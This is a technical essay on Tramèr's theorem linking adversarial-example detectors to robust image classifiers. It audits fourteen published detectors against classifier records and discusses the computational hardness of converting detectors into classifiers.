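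Tramèr lists two further limits on robust classifiers that carry over to detectors. One is a trade-off between robustness to different types of alteration, which he and Dan Boneh had proved earlier. The other is Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust classification can require more training data than ordinary classification. This result carries over because the forward construction builds a classifier from the finished detector without further training examples, so a detector trained on few examples yields a classifier that needed equally few.

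## Fourteen published detectors judged by the proof

Theorem 4 lets readers compare a detector's claimed robustness with that of known classifiers. A robust detector at radius ε implies an equally robust classifier at ε/2, and researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are. Tramèr used this to check fourteen detectors published between 2017 and 2021. For twelve of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best one he knew of.

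### Turning published figures into robust accuracy

The theorem concerns robust accuracy with detection, but most detector papers report false-positive and false-negative rates. To convert these rates, Tramèr also needs the clean error, the share of natural images that the underlying classifier mislabels.

If the reported false-negative rate (FNR) holds for the strongest possible attack, the robust risk is at most the sum of this rate, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the clean error, so

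$$1-R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)\ \geq\ 1-\big(\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+\text{clean error}\big)$$

The sum can count the same picture more than once. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 natural pictures and that the detector rejects 20, including those 5. The formula then subtracts 25 failures, although the detector fails on only 20 pictures. The result is therefore a lower limit on what the authors claim. Both rates must come from the same threshold. If a paper gives a whole curve of rates, any point on it is valid, because the authors claim every point they publish.

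Tramèr then compares the result with the best classifier at half the radius. The detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds a class for adversarial examples, shows why a comparison at the same radius would be unfair. Tramèr lists it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that radius an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of 0.5. A classifier must give this image a single label, which is wrong for nearly all digits, but a detector can reject it. At a radius of 0.25, black pixels stay at or below 0.25 and white ones at or above 0.75, so most digits remain legible. The classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 94% at this smaller radius.

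### Two claims worked through

Miller and colleagues published a detector for CIFAR-10 in 2019. Their results amount to a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. If these results hold, Theorem 4 implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45. Tramèr attacked a classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, the most robust one he knew of that used no external training data, and found that its robust accuracy at this radius was 30%.

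The second case needs the conversion formula. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, describe a detector that finds a picture's nearest neighbours at each layer of the network and checks whether their classes fit the predicted label. Their CIFAR-10 network labels 95.45% of natural pictures correctly, which leaves a clean error of about 5%. At an ℓ2 radius of 4.0, the detector misses at most 19% of adversarial examples while rejecting at most 20% of natural pictures. This gives

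$$1-(0.05+0.19+0.20)=0.56$$

The implied classifier has at least 56% robust accuracy at a radius of 2.0. Rebuffi's classifier has 10% there.

On MNIST, the same detector misses at most 5% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of at most 20%, and the network's clean error is about 1%, so the formula gives 74%. We can tell without Theorem 4 that this cannot be the worst-case figure. The radius is 8.9, which Tramèr points out is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that radius, an attacker can usually replace a 3 with a genuine picture of another digit, which any useful detector has to accept.

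Raghuram and colleagues knew of the earlier re-evaluations and tried to test their detector against an informed opponent by designing their own adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the network completely but the detector only in part, and may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses. The attack looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes most of its neighbours come from a wrong class, always the one the network ranked second.

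A worst-case attacker would use the whole radius, try all nine wrong classes, and optimise the score that the detector computes, whereas this attack optimises only the neighbour counts. For the standard attacks in their main experiments, Raghuram and colleagues also chose the settings that produced the smallest alterations, to make detection difficult. This is sensible if the attacker does not know about the detector, but an attacker who does can use any additional distance to disguise the picture.

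They tested their detector against five earlier ones and found it better in almost all cases. This comparison could not have revealed the problem, because a weak detector can still outperform weaker ones.

### The fourteen detectors

Earlier sections described five of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr examined: those by Grosse, Feinman, Lee and Xu and their respective colleagues, and "The Odds are Odd" by Roth and colleagues. The other nine are Miller's, Raghuram's and seven more: Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Ma and colleagues (2018), Ma and Liu (2019), Li and colleagues (2019), Jha and colleagues (2019), Yu and colleagues (2019), and Yin and colleagues (2020). The table has sixteen rows because it lists two of the detectors on two data sets each.

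| Data set | Detector | Radius ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse | ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% | +4 |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues | ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% | +27 |
| MNIST | Raghuram | ℓ2 8.9 | 74% | 0% | +74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | +24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman | ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% | +7 |
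| CIFAR-10 | Miller | ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | +45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% | +46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | +11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% | −13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee | ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | +22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Li | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | +36 |
| ImageNet | Xu | ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% | +13 |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% | +13 |
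| ImageNet | Jha | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% | −25 |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | +46 |
| ImageNet | Yu | ℓ∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% | +2 |

Nine detectors exceed the best classifier by more than ten points. The Grosse, Feinman and Yu detectors exceed it by less, and the Roth and Jha detectors don't exceed it.

This comparison can show that a claim is surprisingly strong, but not that it is true. Roth's detector passes the test with a claim of at least 66%, which looks modest next to a classifier with 79%. A reader with only the table would have no reason to doubt the claim, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detection rate to 0% in 2020, at the same radius of 8/255.

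### A breakthrough or an error

If the figures are right, Miller and colleagues found a way to build a classifier with two and a half times the robust accuracy of the best one known, but they didn't mention it. The other authors whose results imply such a classifier didn't mention it either. This reminds Tramèr of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. One sign is that the method seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps even something false, and the authors never discuss it.

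Tramèr therefore concludes that either the designers of these detectors made a huge advance in robust classification by accident, or their figures are wrong. The theorem doesn't establish which is true, but he thinks error is more likely. Robust classification remains unsolved after years of work, and many of the detectors are simple statistical tests on a network's features. Simple approaches to robust classification, such as removing noise, compressing the picture or adding randomness, have all failed. Tramèr thinks researchers who still believe their figures should also announce the breakthrough in classification, and accept the scrutiny that would follow.

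How impressive 75% robust accuracy is depends partly on how well people recognise altered pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Three members of the research team tried to label the altered versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which an attack at 8/255 had fooled the team's best model. If people would have recognised all of the remaining 7,371 pictures, their average accuracy would be 90.46%.

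Many of the mistakes are hard to blame on the viewers. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered pictures as invalid because they no longer recognisably showed the labelled class of object, and some clearly showed another. The estimate comes from very few viewers, and the attack targeted the network, so people might do worse against an attack designed for them. Still, the human results give no reason to think that 75% or 80% accuracy is impossible at such radii.

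Tramèr accepts that robust classifiers presumably exist. The forward construction goes further and gives an exact procedure for building one from a finished detector, without further training or examples. A designer with unlimited computing power could also train enormous networks or try every possible architecture. If the detection papers are right, none of this is necessary, because a standard network with a statistical test and a slow search already beats everything that specialists in robust classification have produced.

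This inference also assumes that a slow search at test time cannot by itself greatly increase robustness. Tramèr knows of no method that does this, but he doesn't prove that none exists.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Tramèr chose the fourteen papers partly because their figures were easy to convert. He left out papers that report only the area under the curve of detection rates, a single number that summarises all thresholds, because it doesn't yield a useful limit on the robust risk. So "twelve of fourteen" doesn't estimate the share of all detectors with implausible results. But such results repeatedly passed peer review, including at leading conferences. Tramèr asks future authors to report the robust risk with detection, so that nobody has to reconstruct it.

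More seriously, many of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Theorem 4 needs a worst-case figure, and Tramèr treats their results as approximations of one. If the results were meant only to show that a detector catches certain known attacks, they may be correct without implying a robust classifier. A paper's claim may therefore be true but much narrower, rather than a breakthrough or an error.

The narrower claim is of little use for security, though, because it doesn't cover attackers who know about the detector. Such attackers had defeated both Grosse's and Feinman's detectors in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. A fixed attack may also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the detector's quality. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters pictures so strongly that they are easy to detect. If this is right, a detector could do very well against AutoAttack,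 a demanding test for classifiers, without offering much protection.

The figures for the best classifiers may be too low. Tramèr took existing classifiers and attacked them at whatever radius he needed, often because there was no established record to use instead. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that many papers test a single radius, typically 8/255. Few people have tried to build the best possible CIFAR-10 classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 1.45 or 2.0. A classifier trained specifically for 2.0 might do better than 10%.

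Tramèr's measurements err in the other direction, because he estimated the classifiers' robust accuracy with individual attacks, and a stronger attack could only have lowered it. On balance, the margins of two to seven points for Grosse, Feinman and Yu are too small to mean much, but a better choice of classifier is much less likely to account for a margin of 45 points.

At least one researcher behind an audited detector, Raghuram, later worked on the same theory, co-writing the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on the cost of rejection.

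### The same comparison with the records of 2026

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made his comparison, so some of the detectors' claims may no longer look extraordinary. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 of its models and gives the records:

| Data set and radius | Robust accuracy of the best model | Its accuracy on natural pictures |
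|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tramèr's comparison includes no results on it for any of the fourteen detectors. All four records belong to models that Amini and colleagues published in 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer ones.

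These radii rarely match the half radii needed here, but a classifier's robust accuracy at one radius still bounds its accuracy at another. A larger radius gives the attacker more options, so robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. If no listed model exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, none exceeds it at 10/255 either. Likewise, the ImageNet model with 62.12% at 4/255 has at least that much at 1/255. Robust accuracy at any radius also can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on natural pictures.

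| Detector and data set | Half radius | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best classifier by the records of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 96% | 85% | at most 95.2% |
| Lee, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75.3% |
| Li, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 13/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75.3% |
| Yin, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.85 | 90% | 66% | at most 87.3% |
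| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 5/255 | 76% | 30% | at most 62.1% |
| Ma and Liu, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 68% | 55% | at least 62.1% |
| Jha, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 30% | 55% | at least 62.1% |
| Roth, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 66% | 79% | at least 79% |

The claims in the first five rows still exceed anything on the leaderboard. The limit for Ma and Liu on CIFAR-10 is the highest accuracy on natural pictures among the 98 models in the ℓ∞ category, so their detector implies a classifier that is more accurate under attack than any of these models is on natural pictures. This verdict is a little less secure than the other four, because a classifier trained for a radius of only 2/255 might keep more of its natural accuracy than models built for 8/255.

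Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim is probably no longer surprising. The best model is 78.80% accurate on natural images and 62.12% accurate at 4/255. Linear interpolation gives about 75% at 1/255, well above the 68% that the detector implies. The claim would remain ahead only if the model lost almost 11 of those 17 points by 1/255. The detector still counts among the twelve because of its CIFAR-10 result.

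The verdict on Xu's feature squeezing may have changed as well. The method implies 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but RobustBench has no ImageNet ranking for that distance. Tramèr's ImageNet classifiers came from a library published in 2019. By Bunzel's figures, the robust ImageNet models of that year averaged 62.56% on natural pictures. A classifier with that accuracy could not have reached 67% at any radius, because robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on natural pictures. By 2024 the average was 77.35%. Part of the gap on ImageNet thus came from weak classifiers rather than exaggerated detection claims.

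A gain of a few points would reverse the verdict on Feinman and Yu, and the records don't rule that out. They don't rule out the gain needed in Miller's case either, since they show only that no listed model can exceed 87.3% at 1.45. But the best classifier there would have had to rise from 30% to 75%. By comparison, the record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most closely watched setting, rose from 71% in 2023 to 75% in 2024. Raghuram's CIFAR-10 claim would require a jump similar to Miller's, from 10% to 56%. RobustBench doesn't cover MNIST, so it can't be used to judge Grosse or Ma and colleagues. Raghuram's MNIST result remains impossible as a worst-case claim whatever the records are.

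Because the forward construction adds no training examples, a detector should be compared with a classifier trained on the same amount of data. Tramèr excluded CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with external data for this reason, and his figures are still a lower limit on what CIFAR-10 classifiers can do. About a quarter of the models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 category used additional data, as did one of the 30 ImageNet models.

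It has also become harder to separate models trained with additional data from those trained without it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% at 8/255 by training on 500 million samples, with seven computer-generated pictures for every real one, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. One of their models was trained only on generated pictures and still reached 71.7%. If the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, it is debatable whether its output counts as more data or as another way of using computation. The five verdicts at the top of the table don't depend on the answer, because the records cover all listed models, with and without additional data. A claim that exceeds the best result among all these models also exceeds the best result from the standard training set alone.

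### Certified detectors and classifiers

A weak attack cannot inflate the figures for certified defences. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021).

| Detector's radius | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

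Neither of the detector's results exceeds the classifier's, and the two are within two points. The reverse construction would turn Zhang's classifier into a detector with 39% at 8/255, but that detector would be too slow to use. Sheikholeslami's detector comes close to this figure and runs efficiently. Tramèr takes this match as support for his view that, with current techniques, a reject option lets a model reach the same accuracy at about twice the radius. The gain in accuracy at a fixed radius is small, with 37% for the detector and 33% for the classifier at 8/255.

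The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as Tramèr points out. A certified detector well above the classifier's figure wouldn't have been suspicious in the way Miller's 75% is, because anyone with unlimited time can certify a classifier by trying every possible picture within the radius. At 4/255 each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so the number of pictures is finite, though far too large to check in practice. Such a search would certify the full robust accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. Rebuffi's classifier kept about 79% at 4/255 under attack, twice the 39% that Zhang and colleagues could prove for theirs.

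A certified detector with 60% at 8/255 would therefore have implied only a slow certified classifier with 60% at 4/255, and one at least that good probably exists already. The comparison also covers only one detector, one classifier and two radii. The close match may reflect the state of proof methods in 2021 as much as any limit on what detectors can achieve.

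## Whether the conversion can be made efficient

A fast version of the forward construction would turn a good detector into a practical robust classifier. It would also make claims like Miller's easier to check, because anyone could build the implied classifier and attack it. Tramèr says the main open problem of his work is whether an efficient conversion exists. He considers one implausible, at least with his method of searching for an accepted picture.

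### What the search costs

The construction needs no further training, so all of its extra computation happens when the classifier runs. A picture that the detector accepts needs only a single run, but a rejected one requires a search. If a detector rejects 5% of natural pictures, the classifier must run a search on those and on every altered picture that the detector catches.

A CIFAR-10 picture has up to 9^3072 candidates, or about 10^2931, within a search radius of 4/255. A computer testing 10^18 pictures per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

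An exact search can use the structure of the network to avoid testing every candidate. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes linear, and finding an accepted picture becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) derives this result for networks without ReLU units. But a network with k ReLU units has up to 2^k combinations of units that output zero, and an exact search may have to go through a great many of them.

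Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended work by Katz and colleagues to the problem of deciding whether any point within a given ℓ∞ distance of an input gets a different label from the input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such a problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The search in the forward construction is the same problem if we treat ⊥ as one more label, since it starts at a rejected picture and looks for a nearby point with any label except ⊥. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can do this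 search for all ReLU networks.

The proof starts from logical formulas such as "(a or b or not c) and (c or d or not a)". Deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every bracket is true is a standard NP-complete problem. Marro and Lombardi build a ReLU network that computes the formula, so that some altered input gets a new label exactly when the formula has a solution.

In the forward construction, the original photograph is usually a solution, so the designer knows that one exists. In the worst case, knowing this doesn't make a solution easier to find. An algorithm that quickly found an accepted point whenever there was one could also be used to decide whether one exists, by running it for its maximum time and checking whether it succeeds.

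The problem is also hard for simpler networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a limit on a network's output is hard even with one hidden layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether a network ever outputs zero is NP-complete even when the network has a single input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four units wide, so depth alone can make the search hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to networks with random noise in their weights.

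These results concern the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how likely the networks they chose are to occur in practice. They also tested ordinary attacks, which are heuristic searches without a guarantee, on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A pool of seven attacks overestimated the exact distance to the nearest point with a different label by only 2% to 5% on average, so heuristic search often comes close to exact search on small networks.

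An exact search is also feasible if the attacker can change only a few positions. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a classifier for strings of n bits that withstands c flipped bits by testing every string within c flips. The number of tests grows roughly as n^c. For 1,000 bits, 3 flips require about 167 million tests, which is manageable, but 10 flips require more than 10^23. The forward construction could therefore be practical against very sparse changes, but not where the attacker may change every pixel.

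The reverse construction has the same bottleneck, since its detector must determine whether any nearby point has a different label. Marro and Lombardi's proof of concept, Counter-Attack, checks this by attacking each input as it arrives. With an exact attack, running the defence is NP-hard. An ordinary attack is much faster, but it may fail to find a nearby point with a different label, and the defence then accepts an input it should have rejected.

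### Three outcomes of a heuristic search

Suppose a researcher runs the forward construction with a heuristic search. An attacker has moved a natural picture x with label y by at most ε/2, and the detector rejects the resulting picture z. The search then looks for an accepted picture within ε/2 of z, with one of three outcomes:

- It finds an accepted picture with the label y. The classifier then labels z correctly.
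- It finds an accepted picture with a different label. By the triangle inequality this picture is within ε of x, so it refutes the claim that the detector is robust on x at radius ε.
- It finds no accepted picture. This shows nothing about the detector's robustness, because the search may simply have missed one. If the detector accepts x, there was at least one to find.

The first two outcomes don't require an exact search, because the proof of Theorem 4 lets the classifier stop at any accepted picture. A researcher who knows y can tell these two outcomes apart, but an operator who uses the classifier on new pictures cannot, because the operator doesn't know y.

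This could make Tramèr's comparison more conclusive. Miller's results imply at least 75% robust accuracy with detection at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. Suppose a researcher alters 100 test pictures by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.45 each, and the detector or the search supplies a label for 90 of them. If the claim holds for these pictures, at most 25 labels are wrong, so at least 65 are right. More than 25 wrong labels would refute the claim for this sample. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30% at a radius of 1.45.

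The 65% would apply only to the attack in the experiment. An attacker who knew how the search works could choose altered pictures that make the search fail. But on a picture where the detector is robust, the attacker could do no more than make the search fail, because every accepted picture within its reach has the right label.

A designer could also return ⊥ after a failed search instead of guessing, which would produce another detector. On every picture where the original detector is robust at ε, the new one would never give a wrong label at ε/2, and it would usually reject fewer altered pictures. This would help in cases like the slightly altered speed-limit sign, where Chen and colleagues object to rejection.

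Nobody seems to have published a test of the forward construction with a heuristic search. The closest precedent is *PixelDefend* (2017), by Song and colleagues, which appeared before Tramèr's proof. It uses a generative model, a network that estimates how probable a picture is among natural pictures. The model can serve as a detector by rejecting improbable pictures, but PixelDefend can also try to repair them. As Serban and colleagues describe it, the method searches around the input z for the picture with the highest probability p:

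$$\max_{x'}\; p(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-z\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

PixelDefend searches near the input for the most probable picture, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. One version leaves a picture unchanged if it is already probable enough, just as the forward construction searches only around rejected pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* advises setting the search radius equal to the attacker's radius, as the forward construction does. The main difference is that the forward construction stops at the first acceptable picture.

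In one early experiment, the search raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 76%, and the version that leaves probable pictures unchanged raised it to 84%. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that two later attacks succeeded against PixelDefend. Both work around defences that hide the gradients an attacker normally follows.

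Such a success does not show which part of the defence failed. If the search ended at a probable picture that the classifier mislabels, the detector formed by the probability test and the classifier is not robust at the sum of the two radii. If it ended at an improbable picture, only the search failed, and the detector may still be robust. Any repeat of the experiment for Tramèr's construction should count the two cases separately.

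### A task with easy detection and hard correction

A fast conversion might avoid the search, for instance by using knowledge of how the detector works internally. But error-correcting codes give a reason to doubt that any such method works for all detectors.

A linear code is the set of all m-bit words that pass a fixed list of parity checks. Each check selects certain positions and requires an even number of 1s among them. If the rows of a matrix H describe the checks, a word z belongs to the code exactly when Hz = 0, with sums taken modulo 2.

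Degwekar and colleagues define a classification task from a random linear code with 2^n codewords of length m = 8n. Class A contains the codewords, and class B contains the same words with every bit flipped. The distance between two words is the number of bits in which they differ. Without an attacker the task is easy, because a learner can work out the code from enough examples by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations.

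The parity checks also provide a detector. With **1** for the word that consists only of 1s,

$$f(z)=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } Hz=0\\ B & \text{if } Hz=H\mathbf{1}\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For n = 1,000, the words have 8,000 bits and H has 7,000 rows, so the check takes about 56 million elementary operations, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second.

This detector errs only if the attacker turns a word of one class into a word of the other. Let ε be 0.2m, so that the attacker may flip 20% of the bits. At most a fraction 2^(−2.2n) of all 8n-bit words lie within that distance of a given word. The other class has 2^n words, so the probability that the random code places any of them within that distance is at most about 2^(−1.2n). Because the code is linear, the distances are the same from every codeword, so the detector has zero robust risk at 0.2m for practically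 every code.

By Theorem 4, a classifier exists that withstands flips of 10% of the bits. Running it requires finding which class a damaged word came from, which is a decoding problem. The number of errors is less than half the code's minimum distance, so the answer is unique, but finding it is believed to be very hard for a random code. Degwekar and colleagues rely on an assumption called *learning parity with noise with preprocessing*. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell a random codeword with a fixed share of randomly flipped bits from a completely random word, even if it receives a short hint about the code that may have taken unlimited time to prepare.

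If the attacker flips a random 10% of the bits, then by the assumption an altered word from class A looks completely random to any efficient classifier. Flipping all the bits of a random word gives another random word, so an altered word from class B looks random too. The classifier therefore answers A equally often for both classes, so it is right about half the time. Longer training doesn't help, because the hint could be the best efficient classifier that unlimited training can produce.

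So this task has a fast and practically perfect detector at 20% flipped bits, but no efficient classifier that beats guessing at 10%. If the assumption is true, no general method can turn every efficient detector into an efficient classifier at half the radius, even with access to the detector's program. The assumption covers any fixed share of flipped bits, so the same is true at a tenth or a hundredth of the radius.

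The detector above and the conclusion about the conversion are derived from the task of Degwekar and colleagues, who do not discuss detectors, and no published theorem seems to state them. The derivation uses the 10% noise from their overview. Their formal theorem lets the attacker flip 2n of the 8n bits, which appears to be too many for even a slow classifier to withstand. Two random words of that length differ in about 4n positions, so attackers starting from the two classes could often reach the same word.

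The evidence for the assumption is good but indirect. Degwekar and colleagues note that decoding linear codes is NP-hard in the worst case, even with preprocessing. Without preprocessing, the fastest algorithms they know for learning parity with noise run in time whose exponent grows almost in proportion to n. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Marro and Lombardi show that searching around an input of an efficient classifier is always in NP, at least for inputs of finite precision such as image files. If every problem in NP had an efficient algorithm, the forward construction would therefore be efficient too.

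### Why photographs may be different

The code example leaves open whether a fast conversion exists for image detectors, partly because a random code gives a search no guidance. Flipping one bit of a codeword typically violates about half of the parity checks, and so does flipping 800, so the number of violations doesn't show whether a candidate has moved closer to a codeword. Many image detectors, by contrast, compute a score that changes gradually with the picture, and a search can try to improve that score step by step.

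People also recognise slightly altered photographs without effort. Tramèr takes this as evidence that some efficient natural process is robust on images, whereas the code task has no efficient classifier if the assumption is true. Image classification could still resemble a milder case, in which an efficient robust classifier exists but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task of this kind would yield one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and underlie much of cryptography. They would be very surprised to find these in ordinary image tasks, and they suggest that researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their proof assumes a single efficient attack that defeats every efficiently learned classifier, so it doesn't cover every way robust learning could be hard.

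An efficient conversion for image detectors would therefore have to use some regularity of photographs that random codewords lack. If efficient robust classifiers for photographs exist anyway, one would also have to show that having a detector makes them easier to find.

### Limits on efficient learning

The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved carries over to detectors because it also covers slow classifiers. Other limits concern only efficient algorithms.

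Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle. A simple linear rule classifies its natural inputs, and an algorithm with unlimited time can learn a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples. But an algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages, as most standard training methods do, needs exponentially many averages. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, later proved hardness without this restriction on the algorithm, using a standard cryptographic assumption instead.

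An efficient robust detector may still exist for such a task. Theorem 4 would turn it into a robust classifier that takes far too long to run, and Bubeck's results with both groups of colleagues don't rule out slow classifiers. Tramèr says that his theorem doesn't extend hardness results of this kind to detectors.

Detection may still be hard for such a task, but that needs a separate proof. Two further constructions by Degwekar and colleagues show that detection is hard for some of these tasks and not for others.

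The first is another code task, but this code comes with a trapdoor, secret information that helps to correct errors. A classifier that uses the trapdoor is efficient and withstands up to ⌊√n⌋ flipped bits. If learning parity with noise is hard, a learner who sees only examples cannot find the trapdoor and does no better than chance. But the same learner can find the parity checks by Gaussian elimination and use them as a detector. This detector is robust up to 2⌊√n⌋ flips, twice the classifier's radius, because the two classes must be more than 2⌊√n⌋ bits apart. If they were closer, an attacker could reach the same word from both classes within ⌊√n⌋ flips, and even the classifier with the trapdoor would fail.

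In the second task, every input starts with its own label, 0 or 1, followed by an error-correcting encoding of a random string s and one more bit. This last bit equals g(s) in class 0 and the opposite in class 1, where g is a function that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance. Reading the first bit is enough to classify natural inputs. If an attacker flips that bit on a class 0 input, the result differs from a genuine class 1 input only in that the encoded bit equals g(s) instead of its opposite. A robust detector must accept the genuine input as class 1 but must not label the altered one 1, so it has to determine g(s). A single flipped bit therefore defeats every efficient detector and every efficient classifier.

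Degwekar and colleagues also describe a version in which g depends on a secret key. An efficient classifier can use the key to classify robustly, but a learner cannot find that classifier from examples.

| Task | Natural inputs | Robust classification | Robust detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | easy | no efficient classifier at 0.1m flips | easy at 0.2m flips |
| Code with a trapdoor | easy | efficient classifier exists at √n flips, but is too hard to learn | easy to learn at 2√n flips |
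| Label followed by an unpredictable function | easy | no efficient classifier at one flip | no efficient detector at one flip |
| The same with a secret key | easy | efficient classifier exists, but is too hard to learn | efficient detector exists, but is too hard to learn |

The last column is again derived from the constructions of Degwekar and colleagues. In the two label tasks, robust detection is as infeasible as robust classification because the label bit is exposed, and the argument does not use Theorem 4.

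Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also show that if a robust classifier exists among a known set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2^d candidates, for example, it grows in proportion to d. Unlimited computation during training could therefore make up for some of the data that robust classifiers seem to lack. This bears on the audit of the fourteen detectors, but it weakens Tramèr's argument less than it may seem to, because his construction trains nothing and uses its additional computation only for the search.

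### Detectors that only efficient attackers cannot fool

Robust risk counts an altered picture as a danger if it exists, even if no one could find it. Cryptographers usually consider only attackers with limited computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, applied the same restriction to adversarial examples and built a detector that is secure only against such attackers.

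Garg and colleagues use digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Forging a signature without the private key takes an infeasible amount of time, though an exhaustive search would eventually succeed. In their task, each natural input consists of the data x, a short signature of x, and the public key. The detector checks the signature and rejects the input if it is invalid. Otherwise it passes x to an ordinary classifier h, which may be very vulnerable to attack.

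An attacker who changes x needs a new valid signature and cannot produce one in a reasonable time. The attacker could get around this by substituting their own public key, so Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, which makes changing it take more flips than the radius allows. They prove that efficient attackers can raise the detector's failure rate only slightly above h's error rate on natural inputs. An attacker with unlimited time can find signatures for altered data and fool the detector at least as often as they could fool h alone, though they must also change the few additional bits of the signature.

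The forward construction fails here because its search also has unlimited time and can therefore find forged signatures. Suppose the signature has 256 bits and an attacker flips 500 bits in a picture of a truck, after which h outputs "ship". The old signature is no longer valid, so the detector rejects the input. If the search covers all inputs within 500 flips, it can find the original picture with its original signature, which gives the label "truck". But it can also find the altered picture with a forged signature, which is at most 256 flips away and gives the label "ship". Choosing the closest accepted input would be worse, because the forgery is closer than the original.

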